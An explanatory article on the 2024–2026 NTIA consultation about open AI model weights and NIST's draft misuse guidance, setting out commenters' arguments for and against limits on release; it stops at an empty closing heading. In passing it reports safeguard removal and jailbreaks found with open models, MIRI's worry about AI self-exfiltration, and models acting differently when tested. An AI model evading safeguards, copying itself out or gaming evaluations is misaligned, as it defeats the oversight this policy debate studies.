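# US federal consultations on open AI model weights, 2024 to 2026: the NTIA inquiry and the NIST misuse guidance

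## The two consultations and the terms they used

In 2024, two agencies of the US Department of Commerce consulted the public about the most capable AI models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the President on communications and information policy, asked whether the government should limit the publication of model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which issues voluntary technical guidance, invited comments on draft advice about how developers should manage the risk that people misuse their models. Both consultations stemmed from an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. NTIA concluded in July 2024 by recommending that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. NIST issued two drafts of its guidance, the second in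 January 2025.

### What it means to publish weights

An AI model uses a very long series of numbers to turn an input, such as a typed question, into an output. During training, an algorithm runs the model on many examples and adjusts these numbers until the model behaves as its developer wants. The final values are the weights. When NTIA (2024) announced its request for comment, it pointed out that a person who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch, and so avoids that expense.

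A developer may publish a model's weights but withhold the training data and code, so "open source" means something quite different for AI models than for ordinary software. Alan Davidson, speaking as head of NTIA, put the phrase in air quotes for this reason in *Remarks of Assistant Secretary Alan Davidson on Open Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023). "Open-weight model" is a safer term for a model whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and others can use the model only through a website or programming interface that the developer or a partner runs.

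In the report that ended its inquiry, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA named three consequences of publishing a model's weights. The first is that other people can customize the model, usually by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a new model; someone might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the developer neglected. Users can also customize a model without new data by storing the weights at lower precision, removing some of them, or merging several models into one. The same freedom helps people remove safeguards, the measures in or around a model meant to prevent harmful use. Users of closed models also get around safeguards, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or through the developer's fine-tuning services, but the developer can screen what they send. NTIA judged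 that such countermeasures do not work reliably on open weights.

The developer also can no longer monitor or control how people use the model. It cannot withdraw access from a user who turns out to be a criminal, and it has no request logs that could help identify one.

Users can also run the model on their own computers or rented ones. This lets a hospital or bank process confidential records without sending them to the developer, but it also means that no one who supplied the model can monitor misuse. Very large or heavily used models are a little easier to control because they tend to run in commercial data centers, where legal tools such as takedown requests work better than they do against someone with a laptop.

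In practice, nobody can undo the publication of model weights. A hosting platform such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, but people who have already downloaded the files can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that lets no single party shut down the distribution. GitHub, which hosts software code, pointed out in its comment to NTIA that most things people post online stay obscure, and that weights become widely available only when platforms help others find them. Platforms are therefore worth examining early on, but they can do little once a well-known model has spread.

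Openness is also a matter of degree, as commenters with little else in common told NTIA. Google described a gradient of access, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned about extreme risks from AI, described a spectrum. Under structured access, a developer gives different users different degrees of access, for example by sharing weights only with vetted researchers. In a staged release, the developer widens access over weeks, months or years and watches for problems at each stage. It can also attach a license that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. Finally, it can combine open and closed release by building a closed commercial product on a public base model.

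The picture of a gradient is misleading in one way, because a developer that starts with a few trusted users can later add more or cut some off, but one that publishes the weights can no longer control who uses them. Most of the dispute in the two consultations is about publishing the weights. Weights shared under restrictions can also become public by accident. Meta meant LLaMA's weights for approved researchers, but they leaked online in March 2023.

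### The charge in Executive Order 14110

In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights and report back to him. Section 4.6 of the order describes "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", and its only example of a risk is the removal of safeguards. The department, acting through NTIA and in consultation with the Secretary of State, had to collect views on the risks of fine-tuning and of removing safeguards, on the benefits to innovation and research, including AI safety research, and on voluntary, regulatory or international ways to manage both. Biden did not say in the order whether he favored limits on release.

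A foundation model is, roughly, a model that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Section 3(k) of the order narrows this. A dual-use foundation model has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights), works across a wide range of contexts, and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of such tasks:

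- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- powerful offensive cyber operations, through automated discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security, CNAS (2023), took the definition to refer to highly capable general-purpose models such as GPT-4.

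Two details of the wording are important for open weights, and both make sense because anyone can alter such weights. The phrase about easy modification means that a model that is harmless as released still counts if a little fine-tuning would make it dangerous. A model also counts even if its developer has added technical safeguards against the dangerous uses.

The size floor, which NTIA read as excluding models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, has held up less well. NTIA conceded that many highly capable open-weight models fall below it. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released after Biden signed the order, outperformed its 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, have only hundreds of millions of parameters. Parameter count is a poor proxy for danger. NTIA told commenters that it also wanted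 to hear about models outside its formal scope.

Section 4.2 of the order also set a reporting threshold, which is separate from the number in the definition but easy to confuse with it. Developers had to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

At a public event in March 2024, during the inquiry, Davidson said that NTIA had already learned to focus on marginal risk (*National Security and Open Weight Models*, 2024). NTIA's report defined this as the risk a new open release adds beyond that of closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open-weight models already in circulation. If a model explains something that any search engine will turn up, it adds no marginal risk, however alarming the explanation may look. NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe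 systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

### NTIA's request for comment

The Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published the request on 26 February 2024, with comments due by 27 March. The request contained a background essay, definitions and nine numbered questions with 39 lettered sub-questions, but proposed no rule. Commenters could answer as many or as few questions as they liked.

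| Question | Subject | Some of what NTIA asked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaning of "open" and "widely available" | Whether a number of recipients (10,000? a million?) should mark the line; how long open models take to match closed ones |
| 2 to 4 | Risks and benefits | How the risks compare with those of closed models and other software; what open weights do for competition, research and safety; what changes if data and code are public too |
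| 5 | Technical means | Which tests can measure the risks of release; whether anyone can regain control of published weights, and at what cost |
| 6 | Law and business | What the history of open-source software can teach; how license terms affect competition and risk |
| 7 | Governance | Whether the government should set standards or restrict availability; what hosting services should do; which countries to work with |
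| 8 | Planning under change | Whether computing power used in training will last as a threshold |
| 9 | Anything else | Other issues and adjacent technology |

Question 7, on governance, has ten sub-questions, more than any other question. But much of the later argument came from two short sub-questions under other questions. In 1b, NTIA asked for an estimate of the time between the release of a closed model and an open one of similar performance, which it later called the policymaking runway. In 2d, it asked how the security risks of open weights compare with those that closed models and ordinary software already pose.

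NTIA received 332 comments. It also counted two public events among its sources, most likely the two where Davidson spoke. The first was the launch at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, on 13 December 2023. The second was the session at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a foreign-policy think tank, on 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed.

### NIST's guidance beside it

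In section 4.1(a)(ii) of the same order, Biden told NIST to write guidelines that would enable developers to red-team their models, or attack them in a structured way to find flaws, and help them assess and manage the safety of dual-use foundation models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a new body inside NIST, issued the first draft as *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), numbered NIST AI 800-1. The Center for AI Policy, in *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), dated its release to 26 July, the last day of the order's 270-day deadline. Comments closed on 9 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology opened consultation on draft guidelines*. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST reported feedback from more than 70 experts and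 asked for comments on a second draft by 15 March 2025.

| Date | Open weights (NTIA) | Misuse guidance (NIST) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the order; section 4.6 | Same order; section 4.1(a)(ii) |
| 26 February 2024 | Request for comment | |
| 27 March 2024 | Comments close | |
| July 2024 | Report to the President | First draft |
| 9 September 2024 | | Comments close |
| January 2025 | | Second draft |
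| 15 March 2025 | | Comments close |

NTIA's report advised the President. Any limit on weights would have needed further action by Congress or by an agency with existing powers, such as those over exports, and NTIA did not examine legal authority in detail. NIST's guidance offers developers "voluntary best practices".

NIST's guidance was voluntary, but on paper it could have gained legal effect in a way the report to the President could not. Section 4.2 of the order required companies to tell the government how their dual-use foundation models performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST" under section 4.1(a)(ii), so NIST's advice could have set the terms of a compulsory report. The order's revocation, which CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* dates to 20 January 2025, ended that possibility.

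### How to read a comment record

NTIA based its findings "in large part" on the comments it received. Anyone may comment in a federal public consultation, so the commenters were self-selected, not sampled. Most of the names in the endnotes to NTIA's report belong to organizations with staff to write such comments: developers such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, the hosting platforms Hugging Face and GitHub, trade associations including BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, and advocacy groups such as Public Knowledge. Academics also commented, including Rishi Bommasani and colleagues.

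These senders selected themselves. Answering even part of such a list within 30 days takes time, and the people who do it mostly expect to gain or lose by the result, or hold strong views on it. A start-up that builds its product on free weights knows what a restriction would cost, while the victims of some future attack can't know they will be affected, so they don't write in. A company can also make its case more than once, in its own letter and through each association it belongs to. The figure of 332 is therefore only a count of letters. If 300 of them had taken the same side, we would have learned something about how well that side organizes but very little about public opinion, let alone about who was right.

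NTIA asked for "specific actionable proposals, rationales, and relevant facts", not votes. A letter therefore deserves weight to the extent that it supplies such material. For example, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, noted in part of a sentence that the release of weights is irreversible, and more letters repeating the point would not have made it truer.

NTIA found that commenters generally accepted marginal risk as the right measure, citing Microsoft, Meta, Public Knowledge and the Center for Democracy & Technology among its examples. Agreement among groups with opposed interests is some reason to think that the measure doesn't simply favor one camp, but it leaves open the harder question of how large the marginal risk is.

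NTIA also limited the record by asking commenters, in the Federal Register notice, to leave out confidential and proprietary information, because it would post what they sent. The letters therefore excluded developers' unpublished safety tests and classified intelligence on what foreign governments do with open models, though both bear directly on the question. Some of this information may have reached officials in other ways, but outsiders can read in full and check only the letters. Before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo held a meeting that, according to the Department of Commerce, included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the research organization RAND. NTIA also ran listening sessions, including a two-hour one for civil society groups that the Open Source Initiative described in *NTIA engages civil society on questions of open foundation models for AI*.

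## Submissions to NTIA against restricting release

The organizations that opposed limits on publishing weights argued that nobody had shown enough marginal risk to justify a limit, and that a limit would have major drawbacks. On the whole, they did not tell NTIA that open models are harmless. GitHub (2024) wrote that the available evidence "does not substantiate government restrictions", but granted that malicious use of open models adds some risk. Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) also urged policymakers to weigh the marginal risk against the drawbacks of a limit.

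### Who wrote, and what they would accept

These commenters had different interests. Meta (2024) had published its Llama 2 model and hoped that developers around the world would build on American technology. GitHub and Hugging Face (2024) host other developers' models. The civil-liberties groups had no product to protect. The Center for Democracy & Technology made their case at length in *NTIA's Request for Comment regarding Dual-Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the ACLU (2024) and its coalition partners asked NTIA to preserve open AI to protect civil rights. Free-market groups came to a similar conclusion for different reasons. The title of Reason Foundation's *AI model openness is a question for the market, not regulators* (2024) states its position, and the Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology-policy think tank, predicted that restrictions would fail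 to reduce risk and would slow innovation.

Two days before comments closed, some of these groups also sent Secretary Raimondo a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Mozilla (2024) counted nearly 50 signatories, including the free-market R Street Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The signatories wanted the agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to review the matter, as well as those responsible for national security.

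Meta praised openness but told NTIA that not every model should be open, and it gave two of its own as examples. It limited Audiobox, which generates speech and other audio, to a small group of researchers because people could use it to impersonate voices, and it did not publish a model that decodes images from brain activity. It also wanted developers to remain free to withhold weights for business reasons. Meta was therefore defending the developer's right to choose, whereas CDT cared about what the public could do with released models. If every large developer kept its weights private, most of the benefits that CDT described would disappear, but nothing in Meta's letter would be a reason to object.

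Four of the commenters named measures that they could accept, or that they wanted:

| Commenter | Measures |
|---|---|
| GitHub | Tests before release; staged release for new kinds of model; scrutiny of applications that make misuse easy |
| Hugging Face | Gated access to sensitive models; documentation; voluntary reporting of which tests a developer ran |
| Meta | Common federal standards for measuring risk; limited or no release for some models |
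| CDT | Government monitoring for models that add material risk; narrowly drawn disclosure rules |

*Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) treated openness as a gradient and weighed the benefits and risks of open and closed models under several headings, including cybersecurity and foreign policy.

### Competition and concentrated power

The economic argument runs roughly as follows:

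1. Training a leading model costs so much that only a few firms can do it.
2. Anyone who has a model's weights can build on it without asking those firms for permission.
3. A limit on publication would remove that option, and small firms would find it hardest to replace.
4. So a limit would leave more power with a few companies.

Besides prices, CDT was concerned that if many employers or lenders screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person for the same bad reason, a problem researchers call algorithmic monoculture. It was also concerned that a handful of companies would decide what information a widely used source may provide.

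To support the second premise, CDT cited three chatbots that researchers had fine-tuned from Meta's Llama, Vicuna (for about $300), Alpaca (under $600) and Koala (about $100). In preliminary tests, they performed close to much more expensive closed systems. CDT also said that a company that fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service can't take the result to another provider, but it can move an open model between hosts or run it in-house. Hugging Face expected data to be the next point of monopoly as training costs fell, and argued that companies using open weights can keep their own data and its value.

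GitHub cited a 2023 article by Federal Trade Commission staff, *Generative AI Raises Competition Concerns*, to support its claim that open models increase competition. NTIA accepted the general point and wrote that open models "decentralize AI market control".

Much of the confidence behind this argument comes from open-source software. GitHub, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative (2024), which maintains the standard definition of open source, all valued that software at $8.8 trillion. The Center for Democracy and Technology reported that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. All four took their numbers from one working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, so they amount to a single piece of evidence, which is about software rather than model weights.

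GitHub likened model weights to a compiled software library, which anyone can copy for free and run. The comparison is fair, but compiled code is the form of software that outsiders find hardest to read or repair. Open-source projects grow because many people edit the source code. Weights come from an expensive training run, and outsiders can adjust them but can't easily rework them. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024), an expert at the Center for a New American Security, found that open weights bring some of the benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

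The main objection is about the frontier, where training costs decide who can compete. A start-up that downloads Llama can sell a product built on it, but it is no closer to affording the training run for the next leading model. Meta's own letter supports this objection. The company cited estimates that training the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and said that a developer who has spent that much may have no business reason to publish the weights. Open competition at the frontier therefore depends on a very rich company choosing to give its work away. Withers added that rising costs and secrecy may lengthen the lag between closed models and open ones. Hugging Face, which was more optimistic, pointed out that open alternatives had followed all the recent prominent closed models, and that Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive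 one for $10 million. But a company that stays behind the leaders puts less pressure on them than one that can overtake them.

Openness can even strengthen a large firm. CDT conceded that Google's open-source browser and mobile operating system had increased Google's structural power, though they also helped many hardware makers compete with Apple and Microsoft. GitHub complained that the licenses of some popular models, including Llama 2, encourage the community to improve the model while restricting certain commercial uses or use by competitors.

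The competition argument is therefore strong for businesses that use models but weak for the number of firms that can train the best ones. It is a strong objection to a broad limit on release and a weaker one to a limit on only the most expensive models. Even the narrower limit would do some harm downstream, because developers often derive small, cheap models from large ones.

### Access for researchers and auditors

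These commenters argued that outside researchers can't examine a model properly if they can only send it questions, and that the public needs models to be examined by people the developer doesn't control. They concluded that someone other than the developer must have the weights.

Hugging Face gave four reasons to accept this:

- Some tests need direct access. To measure a model's energy use, for example, researchers have to run it on hardware they control. To find out whether it has memorized private text, they may need to see its internal calculations, which commercial services do not consistently expose.
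- It is much cheaper to develop a new test on a model that the researcher can run locally, many times over. Hugging Face built its own tests for bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial systems.
- Developers have products to sell, and may understate a model's faults without meaning to.
- A company can change the model behind its service at any time, or edit users' prompts without disclosing it, so another team may be unable to reproduce a result.

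CDT made the same distinction between "black-box" audits, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" audits, which also use the weights. Its best example is a study of racial bias in which Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English. They could not run their full set of tests on GPT-4 because it was closed. The example also shows that outsiders can find serious problems without the weights, though their audits are less thorough and reliable.

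Open models can also help researchers test closed ones. CDT described how researchers used Vicuna to find prompts that defeat safeguards, and could then try the same attacks on GPT-4. But one model's weights only help to audit another if the two models are similar enough.

The argument shows that researchers need weights, but not that everyone should have them. Hugging Face itself distinguished the breadth of access from its scale, and suggested that an independent organization could grant weights to researchers for specific projects. Structured access of this kind would meet many of the needs on its list, but would not settle who controls access. CDT noted that online platforms, including model providers, have actively prevented research that could reveal harms, so a developer in control of access might keep out the auditors who matter most. Secure research environments are another option,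 but Hugging Face warned that they take a lot of computing power and staff. The research case is therefore stronger against secrecy than against a well-run scheme of restricted release, though it is unclear whether anyone would pay for such a scheme.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Another argument, drawn from computer security, is that secrecy gives little lasting protection because attackers will probe whatever they can reach. Openness lets many more people look for flaws and fix them, so over time it helps defenders at least as much as attackers. CDT noted that NIST itself has long advised against making a system's security depend on keeping its design secret.

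Meta said closed models create an "illusion of security". If someone steals a closed model, only its developer has the information needed to limit the damage, and even the developer may not understand the model well. Meta had itself lost control of a model when LLaMA leaked. But secrecy can still offer some protection even though theft is possible.

GitHub divided attackers into states, other organized groups and individuals. States can already train powerful models, so published weights matter more to the other two. GitHub expected misuse by individuals to be frequent but very uneven in skill, and thought it would push society to build defenses. It gave the example of software vulnerabilities, which governments find harder to hoard when many independent researchers find and report them.

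CDT, although on the same side, explained why this analogy may fail. Nobody can read weights directly the way people read source code, so having more people inspect them helps less. The fault in a model is also usually harmful behavior rather than a coding error, and fixing it suppresses an ability that attackers want, so they have a reason to keep the old version. A criminal who skips a model's safety update endangers other people, whereas someone who skips an ordinary software update mostly endangers their own machine.

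Developing a defense against a new pathogen could also take far longer than repairing a software vulnerability, which a programmer may do in days. GitHub noted, however, that the defender is helped by a physical barrier that hackers don't face, since a person who wants a weapon still has to make it. The balance between attack and defense probably differs by harm, which is a reason to take seriously GitHub's request to analyze each one separately.

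Meta and the Center for Data Innovation both cited the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of certain encryption in early web browsers, and Meta noted that officials later rolled back many such limits. The precedent is useful for judging whether such limits work, but less so for judging who gains from openness, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a general-purpose model will help with a much wider range of aims.

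### Stopping harm downstream

GitHub and CDT also argued that limiting weights would mean intervening too early. A model does nothing until someone puts it into a system and uses it, and whether harm follows depends on the other software, the setting and the user's intent. In their view, authorities should intervene at that later stage, when they can often see the harm better and may already have a law against it.

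Civil rights law is the clearest case, since the Fair Housing Act or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to a landlord or lender who discriminates with the help of a model, whoever published the weights. CDT added that developers can combine apparently fair models into an unfair system, so certifying the base model as fair would guarantee little. For other harms, CDT looked for bottlenecks, such as social networks for disinformation and DNA laboratories for biological weapons.

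GitHub argued that few people know how to fine-tune a model for malicious ends, more can run one someone else has prepared, and far more can use a finished application. It therefore wanted policymakers to focus most on easy-to-use services, especially those that generate deepfakes. Platforms can also limit some misuse themselves. Hugging Face compared deliberately harmful models to malware and said it had limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model unusually prone to producing harassing text.

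The argument works well where there is a business or a bottleneck to regulate, but less well for a person who runs the weights privately, because there is no deployer to inspect. Preventing misuse then depends on whether a later obstacle remains, and DNA laboratories are an obstacle to only some kinds of attack. For malicious use, GitHub relied on criminal justice and emergency plans, which often come into play only after something has gone wrong.

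A limit aimed at large models would miss some of the worst existing harms. Hugging Face considered nonconsensual sexual imagery the most serious and pressing risk from new models. It said that the most concerning models fall well below the proposed size thresholds and that actors with moderate resources could train them from scratch. Downstream action is close to the only option for harms like these, though that doesn't mean it would be enough for a rare catastrophe.

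### Publication as protected speech

CDT's constitutional argument is of a different kind, because a limit could be wise policy and still be unlawful. In outline:

1. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers software code that people publish to express ideas.
2. Weights resemble code in the relevant way, or are expressive in their own right.
3. A rule that requires the government's permission before publication is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional.
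4. So courts would probably strike down a licensing rule for weights, unless the government could meet a heavy burden of justification.

The first premise rests on three federal appeals court cases. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Ninth Circuit judges considered export controls on encryption software. They compared a cryptographer's source code to a mathematician's equations and treated the licensing requirement as a prior restraint. CDT quoted the passage at length but noted in a footnote that the court had granted a rehearing and withdrawn the opinion. The opinion is therefore not binding, though judges may still find it persuasive.

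*Junger v. Daley* (2000) also concerned encryption and export controls. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It applied intermediate scrutiny, a more lenient test than the *Bernstein* panel used, because the controls were aimed at what the code does, not what it expresses. Under that test, the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would directly reduce them. CDT wrote that the government had not shown this. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to consider the controls as amended, and did not strike them down itself.

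In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit went further and held that even object code, which machines run, can be expressive. Of the three cases, this is the closest to model weights. But the court upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that decrypted DVDs, again because of what the program did. A court can therefore accept that a file is speech and still allow the government to stop its publication.

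The second premise is the most doubtful. CDT conceded that weights "are not code", and that the earlier judges had thought it important that at least some people could read code. It answered that weights reflect a vast amount of human language or imagery, and that users "read" them by running the model and receiving its output. Since people have a right to receive information, CDT argued, weights might deserve more protection than encryption software. The argument is ingenious, but showing that a model's output is expressive doesn't settle whether the file that generates it is. CDT's practical advice assumed that courts would accept the argument.

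CDT ranked the government's many options by constitutional risk. Licensing before publication is the most vulnerable to challenge, though it would have a better chance with clear criteria, a deadline for decisions and quick access to a judge. Liability after publication is safer, as are disclosure rules confined to uncontroversial facts. Rules about how people use models in housing, credit or employment raise little difficulty, as do conditions on what the government itself buys.

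CDT thought courts in 2024 would be skeptical of a broad limit because its supporters relied on speculative risks and on crude measures such as the amount of computing used in training. The constitutional argument is therefore tied to the dispute over marginal risk, since good evidence that open release adds a serious danger would make a narrow limit easier to defend in court.

US export controls already exempt published open-source software. GitHub asked NTIA and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, to make sure that openly available models also count as "published" and are therefore also exempt.

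## Submissions to NTIA for conditions or limits on release

Several of the organizations that wanted conditions on publishing weights had few objections to the open models of early 2024 but worried about later ones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with losing control of very capable AI, thought that current systems were probably too weak to cause a catastrophe and cited the value of outside research as a reason to make them more open. OpenAI (2024), which sells access to closed models, had tested whether GPT-4 helps people create biological threats and found no significant marginal risk. The Partnership on AI (2024), whose partners include companies, universities and civil-society groups, had endorsed the joint letter defending openness that CDT and Mozilla organized.

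These commenters disagreed with GitHub and Meta mainly about how much evidence a developer should have to provide before publishing the weights of a much more capable model, and who should decide whether that evidence is sufficient.

### A license, a test or a gradual release

People often confuse three proposals: a ban or license above some threshold, mandatory testing before release, and voluntary staged release. Suppose a new model gives non-experts real help in making a pathogen. Under a ban or licensing rule, the government could stop the developer from publishing the weights. Under a testing rule alone, the developer would have to test the model and perhaps report the result, but might still be free to publish. Under voluntary staged release, the developer decides whether to test, who gets access first and when to widen access.

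MIRI wanted the government to prevent the release of AI systems when release is not in the public's best interest. It argued that developers should not publish a model that meaningfully helps malicious people cause significant harm, but it did not design a licensing scheme. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, similarly recommended preventing the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

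Microsoft (2024) was open to licensing in a much narrower case, where a model had certain capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as defined by the responsible agency. The government could then require a license for the model or for the computers running it, or impose export restrictions. Microsoft would have applied this to closed models too, because it considered the harm too serious for the right policy to depend on how widely a model was distributed. For everything else it preferred voluntary frameworks, and it warned that directly regulating open-source development would probably hamper research.

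The clearest request for mandatory testing came in an earlier NTIA inquiry, when Anthropic (2023), another developer of closed models, said the government should require external red-teaming before advanced systems are released. It said NIST could run the red-teaming centrally, or outside researchers could do it through a programming interface. Anthropic has since had to explain how this differs from a ban. In eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*, the company called for mandatory testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks.

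OpenAI wrote that developers of the most expensive models should assess them for catastrophic risk and, if the risk is high, mitigate it before release. But it described this as good practice, not a legal duty, and supported the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute.

The Partnership on AI offered the most detailed voluntary scheme, a set of 22 guidelines that grow more demanding as a model becomes more capable and more widely available. For frontier models, it recommends that developers "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and consider publishing the weights later if safeguards prove adequate. Microsoft also favored phased releases where wide distribution makes a risk worse.

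The three proposals overlap in practice. NTIA noted that the government could mandate staged release. A testing rule could also amount to a ban on open release, even if it treated open and closed models alike. OpenAI said it would not deploy a model that it rated "High" or "Critical" for risk unless its mitigations brought the rating down to "Medium". The developer of a closed model can try to lower the rating by monitoring users and blocking some requests, but OpenAI conceded that a developer who publishes weights may be unable to rely on such measures. MIRI concluded that under OpenAI's framework and a similar one at Anthropic, developers could not appropriately publish the weights of sufficiently powerful models.

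### Nobody can take a release back

The central argument for caution is about mistakes:

1. Nobody can be sure what a highly capable model can do at the time of release.
2. A developer that keeps the weights can respond to a bad surprise by adding safeguards, limiting access or withdrawing the model. One that has published them cannot.
3. A developer that waits can still publish later.
4. So if the possible harm is large enough, the developer should wait until it is confident that release is safe.

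The second premise had wide support. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, agreed that developers can't retract an open-weight model even when people are using it maliciously. Communications Daily's *NTIA Fields Recommendations for New AI Liability Framework* (2024) quoted its comment. Like Google, the council wanted NTIA to treat risk as a shared responsibility.

MIRI gave the most support for the first premise. It pointed out that people keep finding ways to get more out of an existing model, through new prompting techniques, fine-tuning, or "scaffolding" (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in many steps). A developer might test a model competently, find it harmless and publish it, and someone might still discover a dangerous ability a year later.

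The third premise leaves out the harm done by waiting. While a developer withholds the weights, researchers can't study them and start-ups can't build on them, and neither can recover the lost time. MIRI acknowledged the harm to research and proposed that the government fund forms of limited access for researchers, perhaps through the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that provides computing power. This would help academics but not start-ups.

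The irreversibility of a release also matters only to the extent that the release causes harm. The Partnership on AI treated it this way, as one factor in judging whether an open model poses more risk than a closed one. Permanence makes little difference if a new model is no more dangerous than several already online, but it is a much stronger argument when the model is well ahead of anything people can download.

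MIRI's standard of confidence is harder to defend as a general rule. MIRI believed that nobody could reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, even after training, so its standard, taken literally, would have blocked every release, including releases of the current models that it was willing to see made more open. MIRI avoided this result by judging those models too weak to be catastrophic. That seems reasonable, but it relies on the kind of informal judgment that MIRI criticized in developers' safety frameworks. A workable rule needs a line below which developers don't have to prove safety.

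Staged release is meant to replace one large irreversible decision with several smaller ones. OpenAI gave GPT-2 as an example. In 2019, the company worried that people might use this text generator to write phishing emails, so it published a small version first and larger ones later. It saw no significant misuse and eventually published the full weights. The example shows that a cautious developer can still end up publishing, but it is a weak test of staged release because GPT-2 was not very capable. Restricting access to a trusted group also excludes the people most likely to misuse the model, so a trial without misuse is little evidence of what they would do.

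### Watching for abuse and cutting it off

OpenAI also argued that a closed developer can act against people who misuse its model. OpenAI had recently worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with offensive cyber operations. It said that if it had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with the company.

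NTIA, however, took the same case as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available, since the hackers had done so. Keeping the weights private had evidently not prevented this. OpenAI could interrupt the hackers only after noticing them, and a state that loses its accounts can try to open new ones or switch to an open model.

But NTIA's inference is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI has records of what people do on its service, while no outsider would see the same hackers running an open model in their own data center. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, whichever kind adversaries prefer. The hackers may also have chosen GPT-4 because it was better than the open models of the time. If so, they might choose differently once an equally good model is free to download, and how soon that happens depends on the lag between closed and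 open models.

MIRI also favored monitoring but acknowledged its limits, since it thought that finding new jailbreaks may well be easier than preventing them. In a case study of open models and elections, the Partnership on AI found that safeguards that rely on responsible users can't stop determined bad actors from spreading synthetic media, but that slowing them down is still worthwhile.

MIRI also wanted to limit who holds model weights because of a risk that doesn't involve malicious users. It was concerned that a future AI system might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor or secure it, which MIRI called "self-exfiltration". Major developers might learn to prevent this, but if the weights were public, many smaller or more careless organizations would run the model without the same precautions. MIRI wrote in March 2024 that current models were unlikely to be capable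 of self-exfiltration. It also asked for government audits because competition might lead large developers to neglect security.

### Whether to wait for proof of harm

Opponents of limits asked for evidence that open models add risk. If that evidence consists of people misusing a published model, it comes too late to affect that model's release. NTIA largely accepted that this was a problem, warning that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might emerge only after developers had released models with the relevant capabilities, whether closed or open.

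The other side had two good replies. The first is that without a comparison, almost anything could look dangerous enough to restrict, which is why Stanford HAI wanted NTIA to focus on marginal risk. The second is that tests can provide evidence of danger before a disaster happens. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats produced evidence while the company still controlled the weights. MIRI described a similar test, in which people attempt a dangerous task with the model's help, using every feasible enhancement. If the model doesn't help them meaningfully, and they have good reason to think they have drawn out its full abilities, the developer can be more confident about releasing it.

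The dispute is partly about how far to trust such tests. OpenAI called the science "nascent" and asked the government to help develop it. It said that tests of an open-weight model should cover the changes a malicious person could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. MIRI doubted that anyone could do this thoroughly. It thought existing tests covered a tiny fraction of what models might do. It also warned that a model might behave differently if it realized it was being tested, and saw an early sign of this in Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

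MIRI and the Partnership on AI disagreed about who should bear the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive. MIRI put it on the developer, because the public has not consented to the risk. The Partnership on AI put it on the government, arguing that special restrictions on open models should be necessary and proportionate on the best available evidence. Yet it also advised developers to hold back frontier models at first, without waiting for proof that they are dangerous. These two positions are consistent, because it is reasonable to demand more evidence for a legal prohibition than for a company's voluntary caution. Much of the case for conditions supports a staged release but not a ban.

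### Where to draw the line

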